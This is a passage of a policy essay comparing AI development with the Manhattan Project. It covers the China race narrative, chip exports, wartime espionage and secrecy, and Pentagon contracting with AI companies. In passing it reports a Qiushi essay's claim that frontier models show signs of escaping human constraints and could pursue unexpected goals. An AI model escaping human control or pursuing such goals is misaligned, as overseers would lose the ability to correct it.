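Rapid copying doesn't refute the case for a race, but it means a winner would have to use its lead almost immediately or keep extending it. Between 1945 and 1949, by contrast, the United States had time to propose a plan for international control and see the negotiations fail while it was still the only country with the bomb.

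### Drawing lessons from something different

Despite these differences, people can still learn from the comparison. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She searched journal and preprint databases and the wider web for work in English, then followed up the references. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on the nuclear field, engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

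The works fall into four problem areas:

- how societies handle a transformative technology in its early years, including the attempts to control the bomb before and after 1945
- international security, such as deterrence, races between powers and control of essential materials
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model
- safety regulation within a country, where nuclear power is a more useful precedent than nuclear weapons

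Hatz's main finding is that many of these uses don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Nuclear strategy gives people a vocabulary for describing AI, including how it differs from nuclear technology. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. They found that investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

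History can also help people avoid a bad idea. Several works conclude that an IAEA for AI would struggle because software changes quickly and is hard to monitor. The comparison is useful here because the technologies differ. Bold proposals from the past can also make people more willing to consider bold ones now. American officials once seriously suggested handing the world's uranium to an international authority, so an international monopoly on AI chips is at least worth discussing.

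Her case is persuasive, but the selection of works favours it. The review includes only works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, and a scholar who thought nuclear history had none to offer would be unlikely to write one. The 43 works show how people use the comparison, but not whether policies based on it turn out better than policies based on the history of, for example, aviation or electricity.

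Most of them also concern how governments controlled nuclear technology after building it. The politicians and investors who call for a new Manhattan Project want to copy the development programme itself. Hatz's defence applies only partly to their proposal, because copying a programme, unlike drawing a warning from it, requires the conditions that made it work.

Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complains that people in AI conflate two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting civilian material to weapons, while arms-control inspectors check that rival governments are keeping to an agreement about weapons they already have. A plan to monitor AI companies' data centres resembles the IAEA's work, and an American agreement with China to limit superintelligence resembles arms control. Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed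 both kinds of inspection more than technology has. In a podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks.

Some lessons from the Manhattan Project require a closer resemblance to AI development than others. The failure of the postwar plan for international control is relevant to AI if rival governments still distrust an offer that would preserve one side's lead, however much chips differ from uranium. The commission's proposal to give AI suppliers the government's highest priority rating depends on a much closer resemblance. The rating would help if American developers were losing chips and equipment to less important customers, as Groves was losing copper and steel, but the four largest technology companies can already outbid almost anyone.

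## Whether there is a rival to beat

Einstein and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt because they feared a German bomb, and people who want a Manhattan Project for AI fear China in much the same way. Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme, and the Americans continued their own after they found out.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, and the history website HistoryNet says German physicists began work on uranium two years before the Americans. Germany also had a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in a reactor, and quickly rebuilt it after an Allied raid.

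In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Fermi worked, sent an alarmed memo to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bomb was due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds that Compton had no intelligence about Germany and just assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own. Compton wanted his programme to go faster, so the alarm suited him, but Wellerstein thinks it was genuine.

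Compton was right about what the Germans knew. They had seen the same possibilities at the same time, but judged the job harder and riskier than the Americans did. In 1942, just as the United States began its crash programme, they decided against trying to build a bomb. They thought it would take an immense effort that Germany could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. They continued modest reactor research but never built anything like Oak Ridge.

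The Allies learned this gradually. Wellerstein's account gives these steps:

| Date | What Allied officials and scientists thought |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton thinks Germany could have bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German work is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves thinks a German bomb is unlikely but won't rule it out |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, tells members of Congress "we are probably in a race" |
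| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of the same people that there *had been* a race |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist leading the search in Europe, finds no German bomb and no prospect of one soon |
| Spring 1945 | Groves accepts this, after the Allies have seized Germany's materials and scientists |

The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. They also found Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, suspiciously easy to track, and he didn't seem to be running a secret industry. Goudsmit's team, the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies into Europe, searching laboratories and testing river water for radioactivity. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. The mission found the decisive papers at Strasbourg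 in November 1944.

Groves wouldn't accept the British conclusion in January 1944 because there were still "definite possibilities" that it was wrong. He had a point, since spies could have missed a bomb project. But only Germany's complete defeat could satisfy his standard of proof. Wellerstein writes that the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

Groves had a better test, which was to look for a German project as large as his own. He knew how many factories, workers and power stations his project needed, and anything of that size would have been very hard to hide. Wellerstein makes this point in a reply to a reader, writing that after a while one had to imagine the Germans performing miracles to believe in a German rival.

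### Why the work went on

Japan gradually replaced Germany as the target. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. The bomb could serve as a deterrent against Germany, which might have one too, but nobody thought Japan was about to get one, so a bomb built against Japan was meant for first use.

Wellerstein describes this as a slow drift with no single moment of decision, which may help explain why only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos over it. By late 1944 the factories were running, the war with Japan was continuing, and the bomb was months away. A government that starts a crash programme because of a rival may find many other reasons to finish it.

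### The missile gap

Something similar happened in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young nuclear strategist at RAND. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and secret American estimates were that it would have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years, enough for a surprise attack on American bombers. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack, and he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

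Daniel Ellsberg recounts in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that new intelligence in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. He came to think that the missile gap had been "exactly as unfounded in reality" as the earlier fear of a Nazi crash programme, and that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working so hard to close it.

Two false races are a good reason to check whether a third is real, but they don't show that races are usually false. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. After the war, American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb were considerably longer than the four years it took. And it was sensible to guard against a German bomb in 1942, when nobody could rule one out and the consequences of losing would have been terrible.

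An American AGI programme built as insurance against China could provoke China. The Manhattan Project carried little risk of provoking Germany, which was already at war with the United States and knew little about the project. China would hear about an AGI programme from Congress, and it could misread American intentions. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on a new treaty, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Chinese officials could misread Washington just as badly, and an American president who compares a modestly funded science programme to the Manhattan Project makes that more likely.

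### What China is trying to build

Alexandr Wang told Congress in 2023 that "AI is China's Apollo project", a line quoted in Freethink's *How AI is rewriting Silicon Valley’s relationship with the Pentagon*. He was talking about warfare, and said that the Communist Party understood how AI could disrupt it and was investing heavily. Apollo was a government programme with a single goal. Heavy spending on military AI is different, and we can infer little from it about whether China is pursuing AGI. Wang evidently didn't think his claim required an American crash programme, because two years later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against one.

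Jacob Helberg claims that China is racing towards AGI, but Fang finds "no definitive evidence" that AGI is among Beijing's top priorities. People who follow Chinese policy closely think China's leaders care more about making the country self-sufficient in technology, such as chips, and getting industry to use AI.

Chinese official documents fit this view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI+". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes it in its *Research Report on AI Safety Governance* (2026) as a push to spread AI throughout society. The analyst Jiang Yuhao made a similar argument in a Chinese policy journal when Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of AI. Jiang objected that a new name wouldn't help AI to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according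 to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Both examples come from *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong that surveys Chinese opinion. The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly don't think about superintelligence.

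So Helberg may well be right about some companies, but a company's ambition isn't a government programme. OpenAI has wanted to build AGI since its founding, and nobody takes this as proof that Washington has a Manhattan Project. Chinese companies do work more closely with the state than American ones, so Beijing could perhaps turn their efforts into a national programme more quickly than Washington could. That would be a reason to watch for signs that it has.

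In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that the nuclear comparison misleads people into seeing a second Cold War between two powers and overlooking everyone else. A two-way race is easier to describe than one in which French, British and Gulf developers also matter, although the two leaders are far ahead of the rest.

### How far behind China is

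By most measures Chinese models are close behind American ones and getting closer. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

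Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July, caused more alarm than any other model. It ranked fourth of the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had compared, according to Zhou Li's essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), on a Shanghai news site. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts said the gap could narrow to "weeks".

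Other estimates put China further behind. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Amodei estimates six to twelve months. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views appear on the website of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, also says that Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

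The percentages probably make the gap look smaller than it is. If one model gets 90 per cent of a test right and another gets 87, the second makes 30 per cent more mistakes. Scores also bunch together as a test becomes easy for all the models. American companies have released newer models since October. They also keep some of their best models private, so a comparison of public models can miss part of their lead.

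None of these figures measures effort. A company can follow closely without a crash programme by learning from the leader's work, and it may be able to do so cheaply. Bloomberg Intelligence says that Chinese developers use computing power more sparingly than American ones and may give up some performance as a result. Companies behave this way when chips are scarce, and it doesn't look much like Groves's willingness to pay for every promising method at once.

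Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish the weights of their leading models. Zhou reports that these models cost much less to use than comparable American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Low prices and open weights are a good way to win customers, but publishing the weights makes these efforts very different from a secret weapons project, since rivals can download the models.

### Chips

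American export policy is hard to reconcile with a desperate race. In December 2025 Trump reversed earlier policy and let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its advanced H200 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Records that a House committee released in November list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so the records don't show how many arrived (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

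Policy changed again in November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule aimed at chips for data centres that other companies run overseas. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences to ship them to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from using computers in those countries remotely, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). By the time the rule took effect, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had permission (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

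During the war Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium. A government that believed China was racing to build a decisive weapon would presumably treat chips the same way. Supporters of chip sales to China argue that it will depend on American technology if it can buy it and will build its own if it can't. That argument applies to a long commercial rivalry, and would make little sense if the winner were going to emerge in two years.

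Export controls are also the best reason to doubt that China could win such a sprint. Kahl estimates that Chinese companies have about a seventh as much AI computing power as American ones. If AI research increasingly depends on chips, China would need to make or obtain far more of them, or find methods that need far fewer.

### Beijing's warnings

In September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". It worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But a day earlier, the same newspaper had reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks of losing control of AI (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when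 Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's own safety framework says AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

By November the official language was stronger. On the 3rd, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. On the 16th *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival.

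Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The passage may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, but *Qiushi*'s website ran it again eleven days later, so the editors can't have considered it a mistake.

The essay is mostly about other things. Qing complains that rich countries hold most of the world's models and investment, and criticises "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs. Qing cautiously proposes that countries begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Qing wants AI to remain under human control at all times but doesn't ask anyone, including China, to slow down.

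The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also warned of catastrophe for years while building the technology as fast as they could, so a Chinese warning doesn't prove Chinese restraint. Such a warning also lets Beijing present export controls as an obstacle to dealing with a shared danger. But the essay weakens the common argument that China would never take the risk seriously enough to discuss limits.

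The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a formal AI dialogue, and after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they would "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary said the two sides agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. President Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 with a statement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites that statement as evidence that limited agreements are possible. China's published record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail. An agreement that required a concession from either side, such as letting inspectors into a data centre, would be much better evidence of what they intend.

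### Talent and steady funding

Some China hawks think Americans are copying the wrong part of the Manhattan Project. Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), they argue that the bomb came from decades of open science and government support for basic research, not from a three-year rush. They believe China is now applying these lessons on talent and steady funding while America risks forgetting them.

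They are clearly right about talent, since Hitler drove away some of the physicists who could have built him a bomb. The history of funding supports them less. Washington paid for little basic physics before the war, and steady funding was mostly a result of wartime research, including the Manhattan Project. The phrase "endless frontier", which they use to describe America's approach to science, comes from a 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush asked for such funding.

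It may still be good advice for AI. A country that wanted more talent and basic research would spend money on visas and university grants, which is a different policy from the one the congressional commission recommended in 2024. One could check whether China is doing this better by looking at where the best researchers train and work and how steady their funding is. On openness, the comparison would probably favour China, since Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models and the leading American companies don't.

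### Three separate claims

In September, Trump answered calls to slow down AI by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)). Remarks like this combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
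| China competes in AI | True | Model tests and sales, which already show it |
| China's government has a crash programme to build AGI | No public evidence | State budgets, pooled chips, researchers who go silent |
| An American crash programme would improve the outcome | Disputed | How China responds, and what keeps it close behind |

People often support the second claim with evidence for the first. For example, Kimi K3's test scores show that Moonshot is good at building models, but not who ordered the work or why.

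The bomb project left traces that a rival could notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he told Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Similar signs today would be China's leading developers no longer releasing their weights and their best researchers disappearing from conferences. Either could have an innocent explanation, since a company might stop giving away models to make more money. If the government also took over much of the country's scarce computing power, and ordinary customers suddenly couldn't get enough, a crash programme would be the most likely explanation.

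Groves would have pointed out that a small secret project could escape notice. Michael Kuiken gave a similar reason when he told the congressional commission not to wait for the intelligence agencies. But Groves got his proof when Germany surrendered, and nobody is going to search China's laboratories as Germany's were searched. Anyone who starts an American programme because they suspect a Chinese one should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to stop the American programme.

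The third claim doesn't follow from the second. Even if China has a crash programme, an American one could make matters worse by provoking sabotage or leaving no time for safety. Aschenbrenner's argument also doesn't depend on a Chinese crash programme. It requires only that China could steal the important research or catch up, and China is already close.

The case for an American sprint depends heavily on how China stays close. If Chinese developers mostly learn from American models, a sprint will speed them up too, and the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead. If they make most of their advances independently, the United States would lose far more of its lead by slowing down. Researchers could investigate this by comparing how long Chinese companies take to match published American methods and secret ones. A long delay for the secret ones would suggest that China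 is following.

Cai argues that if Washington tries harder to hold back Chinese models, China could go from chasing America's closed models to competing on open ones that anyone can use. China might then stop being a follower, which would work against the policy's aim of preserving America's lead.

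## Secrecy and the oversight of public money

A race against a rival is also the usual reason for keeping secrets. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Germany and Japan, from its Soviet ally and from nearly all of Congress. The Pentagon, by comparison, is fairly open about the fact that it buys AI. It announces deals with AI companies in press releases, and the details outsiders can't find out are usually the work the companies have agreed to do, the terms and the price.

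### How the wartime secret worked

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what their task required. An operator at Oak Ridge could spend the war adjusting a machine's dials without learning that it was separating uranium. The Army vetted staff, fenced off the sites and censored communications. In 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to report rumours of "secret weapons" or anything about atom smashing, uranium or heavy water, according to Gizmodo.

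A few congressional leaders helped the War Department hide the project's cost in its ordinary spending bills, as CAFE recounts, and most members of Congress voted to fund the bomb without knowing about it. Harry Truman, then a senator, came close to finding out in 1943, when his committee on waste in war contracts began asking about the huge plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. The project therefore avoided the questions that other war contractors had to answer, in the same year that the first magnets at Oak Ridge broke down.

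Nobody properly briefed Truman on the bomb even after he became vice-president in January 1945. He received his first full account on 25 April, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president and little more than three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### What the secrecy failed to stop

Army investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks during the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). They missed the most important ones. Groves's security men listened to phone calls and read letters but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

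The philosopher Toby Ord has studied the Manhattan Project for lessons about new technologies such as AI. His *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports one Soviet estimate that spies delivered 10,000 typed pages in all, and lists the spies among the most important people.

| Spy | Position | What the Soviet Union received |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb, in September 1941 |
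| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British team at Los Alamos | Very detailed documents on the implosion bomb |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives and of the device at the bomb's centre |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the same device, and possibly more |
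| Alan Nunn May | British physicist working in Canada | Documents and samples of purified uranium |

Compartmentalisation was probably little use against most of the Manhattan Project's spies, because they could pass on what their own jobs required them to know. An AI company would have the same problem with an engineer who has a good reason to handle a model's weights.

Vetting didn't work either. Groves later blamed the British for failing to identify Fuchs. Fortune (2023) notes that Britain's security service knew he opposed the Nazis but had no reliable evidence at the time that he was a communist. Soviet recruiters rarely offered money. They had more success appealing to the good of the world, and they were also asking people to help a wartime ally. China can't appeal to American engineers as a wartime ally, though Ord suggests that a belief in open technology might move some people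 to leak.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the first Soviet atomic test might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949.

Secrecy had one apparent success. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons down, and very pure graphite works well. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and depended on scarce heavy water instead. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American results, which might have corrected the error. But Soviet physicists published the correct answer in an American journal in 1940. The Germans don't seem to have noticed, and missing it may have hurt them as much as Szilard's secrecy did.

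Three days after Nagasaki, Groves released an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, to make clear what scientists could now discuss and what they still couldn't. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stop a chain reaction. Groves's staff removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised the subject was important.

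### What to keep secret about AI

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb in at least one respect, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. A full account of how a model broke into a computer network could also serve as instructions for the next attacker, and a list of the objects that a targeting system fails to recognise would show an enemy what to hide behind. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a blog essay, argues that if Aschenbrenner is right that AI will be the greatest weapon people ever make, AI companies need much better security than Los Alamos had.

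Ord draws a different lesson from the same espionage. He expects that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. A developer that put off safety research until its AI was nearly ready would then have almost no time to do it before competitors caught up, so Ord wants the safety work done alongside the rest. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that its success may have been unusual. The two positions are compatible, since a company can guard its models as closely as possible and still plan for their theft.

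The strongest argument against secrecy is that it keeps mistakes from being corrected. For two years the American programme did not consider a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons. The slow-neutron design it was considering would have fizzled, because heat would have pushed the uranium apart before much of it reacted. British scientists knew this and sent a report, but the head of the American committee filed it without showing it to his own scientists. An Australian physicist from the British team eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied. No outsider came to correct the Germans, who never discovered their error about graphite.

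A company that says its model is safe may be making a mistake of this kind. If only its own staff can test it, outsiders cannot find out, and a government that relies on the company's word is in much the same position. Secrecy can also worsen decisions inside an organisation and weaken the trust that rival countries need to cooperate, according to work by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz reviews.

Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent and weakened democratic institutions. Some of what happened can fairly be called suppression. Roosevelt kept nuclear policy to a small committee, and Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. Ord considers this a large mistake, since the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. It is harder to assess whether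 secrecy weakened democratic institutions, because the war itself concentrated power among the same few people.

These arguments mostly concern different secrets. Model weights, training methods and the details of dangerous abilities are worth stealing. Information about what the Pentagon pays for a model, who tested it, or what the contract forbids would be much less useful to a thief. A government could keep the first group secret and publish most of the second. Yet Congress and the public currently have trouble seeing the second group, in large part because of how the Pentagon buys things.

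### The other transaction agreement

An other transaction agreement is a government deal exempt from most of the rules that govern ordinary federal contracts. NASA invented the arrangement in the 1950s to move faster in the space race. Congress gave a version of it to the Pentagon's research agency in 1989 and later widened it to the whole department, first for prototypes and then for production. The usual route for a new product, as described by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, goes like this:

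1. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions with short papers, slides or a video demonstration. They don't have to prepare a formal bid.
2. Officials and the chosen company negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Everything is open, including who owns the data and the intellectual property.
3. The company makes a prototype. This can be a new military use for a product it already sells.
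4. If the company won the work in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from it without holding another. The order can be a second other transaction agreement or an ordinary contract. Above $100 million, senior officials have to approve it in writing.

The Pentagon also has to meet one of four conditions before it can use such an agreement for a prototype. The most common is that a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. This can be a company of any size that has gone at least a year without a defence contract under the full federal accounting standards. Microsoft qualifies, and received $1.7 billion through these agreements between 2021 and 2024.

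These agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying, and from the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act. It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court. Under an ordinary contract, the government can cancel on its own authority and the contractor generally can't, but some of these agreements let either side cancel. Officials also get less information about a company's costs by default, which makes it harder to tell whether the price is fair.

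The Army used this route to give Microsoft a ten-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for the headset that the company's employees had objected to in 2019. The hardware and software both had problems, and the Army later reduced the programme. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for another version.

The number of agreements grew from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Their value did not rise steadily. GAO's yearly figures, adjusted for inflation, add up to nearly $17 billion in 2021 (including $3.4 billion for the pandemic), about $12 billion in 2022 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Nine-tenths of the money from 2021 to 2024 went on prototypes. More agreements are likely because in March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made them the default way of buying software.

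### What the auditors found

About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities interested in one field. A management organisation hands out the work. For years the federal contracts database often listed that organisation as the recipient, so readers couldn't see who was doing the work.

In the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021), the Pentagon's internal watchdog warned that the department might not always be getting the best value. It also said that poor protection of prototype data could endanger national security. Acquisition Talk's *DoDIG finds issues in OT reporting, consortium mgmt fees, and more* (2021) reproduces some of its checks against the database:

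| Service | Value in the database | Projects the auditors found | Their real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $22.4 billion | 503 | $8 billion |
| Navy | $1.1 billion | 72 | $95 million |
| Air Force | $1.1 billion | 143 | $627 million |

The blog's writer, who had worked with the database, still found the auditors' explanation hard to follow.

In May 2022 the DoD Inspector General (2022) reported that the Pentagon had no policy for tracking which prototypes had gone on to production. A few months later, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Other Transactions and the Use of Nontraditional Contractors* (2022) examined 34 prototype awards worth $5 billion and found that officials had followed the law in making them. The officials hadn't always checked that a company was nontraditional, but they weren't required to.

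GAO found in September 2025 that the Pentagon still didn't know how often its prototypes led to production. In its report to Congress for 2023, the department had listed 48 contracts as ordinary production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements, but only seven were ordinary production contracts. Officials blamed a data field they had accidentally left out. GAO also found that 94 per cent of the money spent through these agreements went to deals with significant participation by nontraditional companies, but the department couldn't say how much of the money those companies received.

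Some of this is improving. The database gained new fields in 2022, and in 2023 and 2024 officials correctly named the company that did the work in 84 per cent of the consortium records GAO reviewed. The Pentagon also accepted GAO's latest recommendations.

The auditors found poor bookkeeping and nothing to suggest a plot to hide the money. Groves, by contrast, knew what he was spending and kept it from Congress. The Pentagon sends Congress a list of the agreements every year, but officials have sometimes got the list wrong, and they don't publish it. The agreements are also missing from USAspending, the website where people normally look up federal contracts. A member of the public may have to sue to find out what a particular AI company has agreed to do.

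### AI on classified networks

The Intercept, a news organisation, sued. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes more than 400 pages about the deals that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. The deals were for prototypes, the main use of other transaction agreements, but the published account doesn't make clear which legal form each deal took.

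Under all four deals, the companies agreed not only to supply software but also to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, hold briefings and seminars, and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and on threats to the country. The companies would also forecast the risks of coming models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at AI Now and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest. It is one, although the companies also know more than anyone else about the models they are about to release. The best remedy would be for the Pentagon to pay for a second opinion.

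The four deals later became the basis for running AI on classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms for doing so, and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 February 2026. OpenAI's amended contract lets its engineers work alongside military units, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the absence doesn't show that those companies agreed to less oversight.

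The government's lawyers had trouble saying what OpenAI had signed. One document from the lawsuit called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely turn down a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to reporters that it was the final, signed contract, then told them to disregard that hours later, after they had contacted OpenAI, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the clause came from a draft that it rejected, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. They may well be right, but the February version has a section under the same heading, and the government has blacked out all of its text.

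On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The approval covers networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), the department didn't say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying, and some companies were still settling the details. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google had signed four days earlier by amending an existing contract.

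Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond that phrase about lawful use, despite earlier requests. Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the terms were the same for each company and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Warren is a fierce critic of the administration, but these are ordinary questions for a legislator to ask about public contracts. The use of a classified network is a good reason to keep some of the answers from the public, but not from Congress, which has procedures for reading classified documents.

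### What Genesis partners have to disclose

The Genesis Mission shares government scientific data and computing with AI companies, and has no public rules on what those companies must disclose. Trump's order calls for policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, but leaves them to be written after the partnerships form. The Department of Energy's official overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), covers the programme's scientific challenges, computing platform and consortium, but sets no disclosure rules for partners. Individual agreements may contain such rules.

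The department publishes a good deal about the research it funds, including the number of projects and participating institutions, but less about its dealings with companies. If a company trains a model on data that taxpayers paid to collect, the public doesn't yet know whether it will see the model, the results or only a press release.

CAFE objects that Trump started Genesis by executive order, while Apollo and the Human Genome Project went through Congress. Genesis has still had to go to Congress for its budget, and both chambers turned down the White House's main request. Most members of Congress could not have refused a request for the Manhattan Project.

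### The case for buying quickly

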